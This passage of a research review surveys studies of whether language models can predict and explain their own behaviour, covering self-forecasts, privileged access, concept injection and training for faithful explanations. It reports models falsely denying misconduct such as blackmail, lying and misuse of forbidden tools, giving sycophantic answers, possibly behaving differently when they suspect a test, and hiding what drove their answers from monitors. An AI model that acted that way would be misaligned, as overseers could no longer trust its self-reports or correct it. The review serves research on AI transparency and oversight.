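The shares are rough, since they depend on which other models are in the pool. They are also upper limits, because a model might have a stable quirk that it cannot report.

### Answers that flatter the model

A correlation measures whether the predictions are in the right order. A model that predicted every rate 20 percentage points too low could still have a perfect correlation of 1, so Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether predictions were too high or too low.

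On the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly bad, models working from a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On general knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, so the difference isn't just a tendency to give low numbers. The table shows the average error in percentage points, and negative values mean the prediction was too low.

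| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of forbidden tools | –42 | –35 |
| Lying under pressure | –34 | –19 |
| Blackmail and similar misconduct | –33 | –17 |
| Airline: breaking company policy | –12 | –5 |
| Sycophancy | –8 | +5 |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | –2 | +31 |

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about a generic agent because the answers are less biased. That is good advice for the first three rows, where the models badly understated how often they misbehaved. But in the last row, which accounts for over a third of the total shift, the flattering answer was much closer to the truth on average. Predictions from a description missed by an average of 25 points in either direction when the question was about the model and 27 when it was about AI agents. The generic question therefore removes most of the bias without making the individual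 estimates more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they planned.

Part of the shift may come from the phrase "would you", which can be read as a question about policy or as a request for a forecast. In a check on the smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the models were asked about themselves, against 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Blandfort and Pawar read many of the zeros as statements of policy. "I would not lie" may correctly describe what the model is supposed to do, but it will mislead a user who takes it as a forecast.

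### Do stronger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared the frontier models with the smaller ones on four evaluations, because the frontier models never misbehaved on several of the agentic tasks. The frontier models' direct self-reports were better by only 0.02 (interval –0.12 to 0.17). Their predictions from the exact questions scored 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models, and were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general.

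The paper puts this under the heading "Scale buys a better theory of AI, not self-knowledge", but the interval is too wide to support the claim about self-knowledge. It includes an improvement of 0.17, which would be large next to the average self-report correlation of 0.04, and the planned test did not rule out a gain above 0.05. Across all twelve entries, more capable models also tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), though twelve is too few to rule out chance. So far there is no good evidence that scale improves self-knowledge, but this study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

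### How far the comparison with Barnum statements goes

Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch. Similarly, when Blandfort and Pawar described a scenario to models and asked whether they would misuse forbidden tools, every model said it would never do this. Where the smaller models' self-reports varied, they resembled one another more than they resembled the models' behaviour. For decisions about people, two models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 on average, but a model's self-report correlated with its own behaviour at only 0.35.

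Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that training does not reward models for keeping track of their own tendencies. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of how people explain their choices.

The models' answers differ from Barnum statements in two ways. Their denials were often false, whereas a Barnum statement is usually true of the person who reads it. The answers also carried some information, unlike a Barnum statement, which contains only what the reader could have assumed. The models' predictions from the test questions would help somebody who knew nothing about where AI assistants tend to go wrong, but it would be a mistake to credit this to a model's knowledge of itself.

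Models' self-descriptions sometimes differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about chatbot behaviours such as hedging, adding disclaimers and refusing requests. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five traits, and each model described itself consistently on them and differently from the other models. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

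The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with people's ratings of them at an average of only 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The models did differ in how they behaved, since people's ratings agreed fairly well with those of language models acting as judges (0.51).

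Contreras compared models with one another, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model, so a self-report can fail the two tests for different reasons. A model's questionnaire profile may look specific because it is stable and unlike any other model's, yet not match how the model behaves. Questionnaire answers can also fail comparisons within a model. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), for several traits, models tended to show less of the behaviour where they rated themselves higher.

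### Models that can name a habit

The best evidence that a model's description of its behaviour can be about that model comes from models that researchers trained to have particular habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples). One set always favoured the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, but never described this pattern. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained to write code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

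These self-reports aren't generic. A model that relied on a theory of AI assistants would have called its code secure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with a very small adjustment to a single layer of each model. All of the answers about risk reflected the trained habit, as did 85% of those about insecure code. In a third setting, a model learned to steer its conversation partner into saying a secret word, and 56 to 66% of its answers reflected this, depending on the word. When the researchers applied the adjustment for one habit and asked about the other, only 10 to 22% of answers fitted the habit they had asked about, so the training had not simply made the models claim any habit they were asked about.

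Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. This suggests a modest explanation, that the same internal change that makes a model choose risky lotteries also makes it more likely to write "risk" about itself. The description would still be true of that model and false of most others, which is enough to pass the test of not fitting just any model.

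These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. The trained habits were strong and simple, and a model could report them in one word or number. Nobody asked the models which lotteries they would refuse, or in which programs they would leave a flaw. Blandfort and Pawar asked about ordinary tendencies that vary from one situation to the next, and a model might well describe itself correctly as risk-taking but fail to predict when it will take a risk. Even when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on the models' own measured behaviour, the gains were narrow.

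### Preferences that match behaviour

Models' stated preferences can also predict what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, took 72 possible recipients of a donation and asked five models, for every pair, which had the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the models which of two recipients to give it to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

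Those correlations are far higher than the averages of 0.04 and 0.24 that Blandfort and Pawar found when they asked models about themselves, but the two questions about recipients are nearly the same. An adviser that thinks one charity does more good will naturally recommend it, so it can be consistent without knowing anything about its own behaviour.

When Slama and colleagues didn't push the models to answer, all five refused more often to give donation advice when they ranked the recipients low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). The stated preferences therefore predicted behaviour that the models hadn't been asked about. On a reading test with a prize for a named recipient, however, two models did better for recipients they preferred, one leaned the other way and two showed no clear effect. The differences were under one percentage point. Longer tasks that required tools showed no sign of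 an effect, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

A model's preference can also predict its refusals even when the model doesn't mention that preference. On the reading test, some models said they declined because answering would be cheating, even where the pattern of refusals suggested they declined because of the recipient.

Blandfort and Pawar object that studies like this one don't compare a model's statements with a prediction made without consulting it. This matters because models tend to have similar preferences; *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that those it measured were "generally pretty similar across models". Another model's ranking of the recipients might therefore have predicted the refusals nearly as well. Until someone tests this, the results show that a model's preferences can predict its behaviour, but not that those preferences are distinctive to that model.

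A model's preferences can be consistent without showing up in what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models' preferences were consistent enough to predict 94% of their further choices between outcomes, but the study reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour.

### Objections to the prediction test

A single number may be a poor way to express a model's information about its own behaviour. That information might include that the model holds firm on arithmetic unless the user claims to be a professor, which "12%" can't convey. The format does seem to matter, since the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when Blandfort and Pawar instead described two situations and asked the model which one it was more likely to act in. They didn't ask this form of the question about AI agents in general, which would have been the direct control, but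 the answers fitted other models' behaviour about as well as the model's own.

The objection has less force for the predictions made from exact test questions. The model judged each question separately and the researchers averaged the results, so the model could take account of a professor in one question and not in the next. For sycophancy, there is also some evidence that models have knowledge of their behaviour that their answers fail to convey. Some models consistently rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most, and reversing their answers improved the predictions. The study did not test free-text self-descriptions, which could state conditions explicitly.

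Second, models may recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, which Blandfort and Pawar couldn't check. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose blackmail or similar misconduct in the final test, but they might have behaved well because they suspected a test. If so, their real rates of misbehaviour are higher than the measured ones, and their self-reports are more flattering than the results suggest. But a model might also treat a far-fetched blackmail story as fiction and choose blackmail as part of the story. Its claim that "I would never do that" could then be true of real use but count as an error in the test.

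The agentic tasks raise a different problem, because in most of them the models saw only how the task began. In the airline help desk task, the customer spends up to 40 of the agent's steps demanding something that company policy forbids. A person who saw only the opening message might also be unable to say whether they would eventually give in. These low scores may therefore reflect how hard it is to forecast a long conversation.

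Even when models saw the exact questions in the five evaluations without long interactions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only about 0.31 with their behaviour, compared with 0.37 for their predictions about AI agents in general. The blackmail scenarios also included all the emails that the model would read, yet the models still put their own chance of misconduct near zero. Blandfort and Pawar got much better predictions for blackmail with a cruder method. They had another model invent similar scenarios from a short description, then ran the models on them and counted what they did. The counts correlated at 0.56 with the models' behaviour in the real evaluation, compared with 0.18 for the models' predictions about themselves. Invented scenarios were mostly a poor guide on the other evaluations, so they can't simply replace asking models to predict their behaviour.

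## Whether a model's explanation holds information an outsider lacks

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's debt was too high for her income. A model from another company reads the same application, also refuses it, and gives the same reason. If the second model's explanation predicts the first model's later decisions just as well, the bank gained nothing by asking its own model instead of the other one, even if the explanation is useful.

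A model has *privileged access* if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes this as a possible reason to use models to interpret themselves. The evidence for privileged access looks contradictory, partly because researchers use different outsiders for comparison.

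### Which outsider?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model with a second model that had trained on the same facts about the first. The test works as follows:

1. Record a model's replies to many prompts. Asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, for example, it replies "Togo".
2. Train the model to answer questions about its replies without writing them out first. If the question is what the second character of its reply would be, the right answer is "o".
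3. Train a second model on the same questions and answers about the first.
4. Ask both models about the first model's replies to kinds of prompt that neither saw in training.

If the first model predicts better, it must be drawing on something besides the training examples, because the second model had those too.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted features of its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted features of Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so each model was the better predictor of its own replies. When the researchers then changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions followed the new behaviour, although they had not trained it on facts about that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations. A model trained on a fixed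 set of explanations came to describe its own changed behaviour better than the behaviour in the training set.

The 2024 study had mixed results, and later papers accurately report different parts of them. Mayne and colleagues cite it in support of privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues write that it found none for prompts containing hints. The model was no better than the outsider at predicting whether a user's opinion would sway it (74.5% against 76.5%). Models also struggled to predict features of long replies, such as stories. Before training, they did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The study therefore supports privileged access to simple features of short replies, in models trained to report them.

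*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

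Song and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. An earlier study had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether their temperature was high or low, and had counted a correct answer as introspection. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models, but sometimes asked for a "factual" sentence and sometimes for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none of them did better than chance.

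These self-reports were clearly generic, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to report accurately. The software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network never receives the setting and could only infer it from the resulting words.

The result from Binder and colleagues may not meet the stricter standard either, although Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged self-access. Anyone who wants to know the second character of Llama's reply can run Llama on the prompt. This takes about as much compute as asking Llama for a prediction, and it is right far more often than Llama's predictions are (48.5%). The stricter standard makes sense for people who can run the model. A loan applicant can't, so for her it matters more whether another model could have given her the same information.

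### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation holds information an outsider lacks, using predictions about patients, employees and bank customers. They replaced each model's explanation with ones from models in other families (such as Gemma or Claude) that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, and simulators from outside those families. The table shows the normalised gain from each kind of explanation.

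| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation | Advantage of own explanation, in points | Outsider's gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

(Some advantages differ slightly from the gap between the two gains because of rounding.)

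Models' own explanations did better in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But they are small. Given how often the simulators were right without explanations, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points means about one extra correct prediction in every 80 to 200.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. In its explanation, GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's details to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's, so the explanations were specific to the models in this case.

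The advantage of a model's own explanations can't come entirely from repeating a chain of thought that an outsider hasn't seen, because the Gemma models don't reason at length and still had the advantage. When the researchers swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, the models' own explanations were better by 3.4 and 8.9 points. More reasoning didn't consistently increase the advantage.

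The swap doesn't establish Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that models have self-knowledge that external methods of explanation "cannot replicate". Each outsider had explained its own decision, not the other model's, and had seen none of the other model's decisions. The outsiders in the 2024 study had trained on many examples of the first model's behaviour, and an outsider with that much evidence might close a gap this small.

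The models may not have needed to introspect, either. If GPT-5.2 believes that new employees are the most likely to leave, it can use that belief both to make the prediction and to explain it. A model with a somewhat unusual theory of why employees leave would have a small advantage over outsiders in explaining its predictions, even if it had no record of how it made them.

### Why a shared explanation need not be vague

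An outsider's explanation provides about 88 to 95% of the gain, so the explanations are generic in the sense that they would fit other models. But empty explanations, whether from the model or an outsider, would not have helped the simulators much, apart from any placebo effect of reading text that supports the original answer.

Models can also share criteria. If two banks' models both refuse applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, a specific explanation from either model will also predict the other's decisions. The swap would then show no advantage, even if each model had perfect access to its own criteria.

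Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, show how agreement between models can hide privileged information. They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on its internal activity as it processed the question. Other probes predicted whether the first model's answer would be correct from the activity of a different model as it processed the same question.

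Across all the questions, outside probes did about as well as a model's own probe for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed.

The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On mathematics it still had no advantage. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

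Using only questions on which the two models disagree probably exaggerates the advantage. A sign that the outside model knows the answer is useful when the models agree, but on these questions it always leads to the wrong prediction. Even so, the differences were small. In a version of the test that included a larger fourth model, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 on one set of trivia questions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The probes also read internal activity directly, so the result doesn't show that a model could put this information into words.

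Researchers could use the same idea to improve the swap between explanations by scoring only the changed cases on which the two models gave different answers, as the models did about the employee. If a model's explanations contain nothing specific to it, they should score no better than the outsider's, even on these cases.

### Success without looking inward

Some tests that seem to require privileged access can be passed without it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's internal activity. The researchers showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

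Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the numbers representing each input word before the model processes it in context. The classifiers matched or beat the model. The sentences described everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, so the model could have picked up on a difference in the sentences themselves. When the researchers instead used a pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

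The same problem appeared in a test of whether models can report how strongly they hold a belief. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris might be given a text that says it is Rome. Researchers measured from the model's internal activity how strongly each answer was represented, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true answer and 54% about the false one. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict scored 50% and 55%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, which learned from up to 450 examples, while the model was given 30.

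The models may still have used their internal states in these experiments. But an outsider could do as well without seeing those states, so the models' success is not evidence of privileged access.

### Planting a cause inside the model

Researchers can rule out guessing from the text by planting a cause in the model's internal activity instead of in the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with a method called *concept injection*:

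1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its internal activity. Subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents dust.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask what it detects.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activity while it reads the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought and identifies it correctly, and does so before it has mentioned the word.

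The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so someone reading only the prompt couldn't know about it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best strength and place in the network for the injection. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

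Lindsey calls the model's ability to detect injected concepts "highly unreliable". When "ocean" was injected, the model once replied that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the prompt didn't mention injections and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, the experiment verified only that the model had detected and named the concept, so the model may have invented its claims about how the thought felt.

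Models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection appear in the middle of an open model's network and weaken before it writes its answer. The paper also cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though its false alarm rate also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

Models can also detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open models detected many injections and gave no false alarms, but they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. "I detect a thought about apples" sounds specific, but if a model says this regardless of which concept researchers inject, they learn only that it detected an injection.

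Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt instead told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported these as injections too. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual.

Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish this from an injection. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40% of real injections to an injection and 38% to the prompt. It reported an injection in only 17% of the trials with a manipulated prompt, so its answers contained some information about the cause. The researchers had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested. Those models could often report an injected concept while correctly copying an unrelated sentence, so they didn't simply confuse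 injections with text.

In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between things like flats or holidays on behalf of imaginary people. Random numbers determined how much each person cared about each feature. The models saw examples of choices but not the numbers. When asked in a new conversation how much weight they gave each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Untrained models' answers were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense wasn't enough to guess them. Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

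These reports are closer to ordinary explanations than reports of injected concepts are, because they describe what the models' decisions depended on. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices. Such an observer would have been more accurate than these models, because the researchers estimated the weights from the models' choices and checked the reports against those estimates. The reports therefore held information that an outsider who saw a single conversation would lack, but not one who could test the models repeatedly.

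### Explaining one decision and forecasting many

These results can be reconciled with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found almost no self-advantage when models forecast their general tendencies. A model could be slightly better than outsiders at explaining one decision without being better at forecasting its general behavior.

When a bank's model explains a refusal, it can reread the application and draw again on whatever made debt seem important. But the share of self-employed applicants it refuses depends on many separate conversations, and the model normally has no access to the others when it answers. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar distinction. They argue that the calculation that produces a reply can contain a property of that reply, but no single calculation contains a rate across situations. Consistent with this, training models to predict their own replies to single prompts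 improved those predictions but not the models' forecasts of their own tendencies.

The difference between the tasks doesn't fully explain the differing results. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models saw the exact questions and judged each one separately, a task close to the one in Binder and colleagues' 2024 study, yet they had no clear self-advantage. Training may be the reason, since Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly until they had trained on 30,000 examples. But Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt and found no self-advantage, so training doesn't guarantee one.

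Mayne and colleagues could detect a small self-advantage for explanations, about one extra correct prediction in a hundred, because they had 7,000 pairs of cases and several simulators for each. Blandfort and Pawar made much less precise comparisons, so they could also have missed a similarly small self-advantage in forecasting.

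## Training models to explain themselves specifically and correctly

Without special training, models' explanations help simulators only modestly, so researchers have tried training models to write better ones. They can score an explanation by how well a simulator predicts the model's behaviour from it, and check the predictions by running the model. This is a better basis for training than raters' judgments or a count of false statements. Raters can't tell whether an explanation is true of the model, and counting false statements favours explanations that make few claims.

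### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Hase and Potts applied this idea to chains of thought, in a method they call counterfactual simulation training. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats steps 2 to 5:

1. Prepare pairs of questions. In one version of the method, the first question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other version, a language model changes the question more freely, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
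2. Run the model on both questions.
3. Show a simulator the model's reasoning and answer for the first question, and have it predict the answer to the second. Have it predict again without the reasoning, to see whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, have the model rewrite it until the simulator predicts correctly, for up to ten attempts. Where a cue changed the answer, the rewritten text admits this outright.
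5. Train the model to produce the helpful reasoning and avoid the unhelpful reasoning.

The last step minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = –R × log p(good | x) – 0.4 × R × log(1 – p(bad | x))

Here x is the question, "good" and "bad" are helpful and unhelpful reasoning, each with its answer, and R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The first term makes the good text more probable, and the second makes the bad text less probable. Hase and Potts also train the model on its own answers to the second questions to keep those answers stable.

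In one test question, a woman had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, and the user didn't think this was wrong. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the act was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that people typically judge this unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still agreed with the user, but a reader could now tell what it would have answered without the user's opinion.

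In tests with planted cues, training raised the monitor's G-mean, which rewards both catching changed answers and avoiding false alarms, by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of changed answers the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms were below 3% after training, so the model hadn't just learned to blame the cue every time.

When the changes to the question were freer, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two figures are measured differently, but that can't explain the gap. If a cue had changed a third of the answers, catching another 75% of those changes would have raised accuracy by 25 points.

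A more likely reason is that one sentence can solve the cue task. Every question had two options, so a monitor that reads "I followed the user's opinion" can infer the other answer. But no stock sentence lets a monitor predict what the model will answer when "most" becomes "least". The model's own rewriting showed the same difference, succeeding nearly every time for cues but at best 70 to 80% of the time for freer changes. On two of the four sets of questions, the small gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from its reasoning.

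The improvement also hardly extended to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. In tests with a Qwen model, the monitor's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect that this is because language models have trouble with negation. They also saw no transfer between planted cues and freer changes, so a model that has learned to disclose one kind of influence may still leave out others.

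Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone, in which the model made eight attempts at each question and learned from the scores. Reinforcement learning took over ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and it did worse on unfamiliar cues (67% against 81%). It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting made the reasoning more faithful without making it longer (133 words).

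### Finding causes that nobody planted

Training on planted cues teaches a model about planted cues. To collect more varied causes, Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE, which investigates surprising behaviour in four stages:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag surprising behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt. The investigator also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
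3. Let the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, running the model again each time and counting how often the behaviour appears.
4. Have a judge rate how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation. For test data, keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The `randomNum` error in Gemma 3 27B came from this process. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter and adds the second, so the parameter named "max" isn't a maximum. The investigator tried other names and contexts.

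| Version of the function | Share of replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Original names, without the surrounding program | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment saying what each one does | 73% |

The error depends only on whether the two names appear together in the program. "The model made a slip in its arithmetic" would also be true, but it would lead a reader to expect about the same error rate in every row.

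Karvonen and colleagues then turn each investigation into up to two true claims and two false ones. Every claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour appears by at least 30 percentage points. A claim is labelled true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The false claims come from ideas that the investigator thought worth testing, so they are hard to dismiss at first glance.

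Even the investigator's explanations were often vague. Some stated only that a model tends to pick a certain name when a story contains certain elements. A filter that kept only claims with concrete causes removed between a third and two-thirds of them. The main results therefore cover behaviour with a fairly clear explanation, though the conclusions held without the filter.

Some of the behaviour resembled the stocking study. Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs. It reasoned that the cartoon had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the cartoon from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only four runs.

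Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help another model judge which claims were true. The tools often detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

### Predictions improved, but explanations became confidently wrong

Karvonen and colleagues also used the investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model ran its own investigations, so it can't have improved by copying a stronger model. In the first kind of training, the models saw one of their own conversations and a claim about an edit, and answered yes or no.

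This training also helped with questions containing planted hints, which the training data didn't target. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its moral judgment. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model initially always answered that the opinion made no difference. It improved less. After training, it correctly answered that the opinion had mattered in 11% of the cases where it had, and never gave that answer where it hadn't.

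Both models also got better at judging claims from new investigations, including some from simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations but had no special training.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 claims about themselves and as many about each other. A model trained on claims about the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the models probably didn't rely on introspection to predict their own behaviour.

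The second kind of training taught the models to write whole explanations. The examples listed the causes of a behaviour, the edits that supported each one, the ideas that the edits had ruled out, and the measured rates. The model has to produce such text without running the experiments, so it can learn to write specific figures, such as "about 97% of the time", long before it learns which figures are right.

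The test with users' opinions shows how specific an explanation can be without being correct. The opinion had changed the model's judgment in half the cases. The table shows how often the model attributed its judgment to the opinion when explaining itself.

| Who wrote the explanation | When the opinion mattered | When it didn't | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% | 50% |
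| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% | 65% |

Qwen3-8B learned to name a definite cause but not to tell when it was the real one. A test limited to cases where the opinion mattered would have shown an improvement from 1% to 84%. The larger model did learn something. Claude Opus 4.8, explaining the same answers as an outside observer, attributed every one to the opinion and so did no better than chance.

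Five simulators read the explanations on new investigations and judged the same kind of claims. The untrained models' explanations helped none of them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The same explanations can make one simulator more accurate and another less accurate. Suppose they point to the right prediction 65% of the time. A simulator that is right 55% of the time without them would improve by following them, but one that is right 80% of the time would get worse.

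These results look worse than those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations helped simulators even without special training. Their models explained decisions about tidy records with about a dozen features, while CHIVE looks for mistakes and oddities in long conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also think their tests may understate what the models learned. On investigations with a single clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often, but the same system produced both the training data and the test.

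### Reports with a fixed form

Training has worked better when the model's report takes a narrow form that a researcher can check. In *Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), versions of GPT-4o learned random preferences from the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth.

The models could already report with moderate accuracy how much weight they gave each of the five features when choosing. The researchers then trained them on correct reports for 50 of the imaginary people and tested them on the other 50. The correlation between the reported weights and those behind the models' choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, and from 0.50 to 0.75 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The best comparable figures for people are only slightly higher.

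Fifty examples are very few, which suggests that the models mainly learned to express information they already had. The format must also have helped, because a model that has to give five numbers can't answer with "all relevant factors" or add causes that nobody asked about.

Similar training improved reports of preferences that the models had from the start, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider might also guess these preferences, such as which cereal a model would choose for Jean Valjean. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to make certain choices may also have made it more likely to describe itself in ways that match those choices.

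Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used another fixed form of explanation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question and trained models to predict whether the answer would change if the hint were removed, and to what. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time after training, up from 8.9% before. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same information about Qwen, predicted Qwen's answers exactly right 58.1% of the time.

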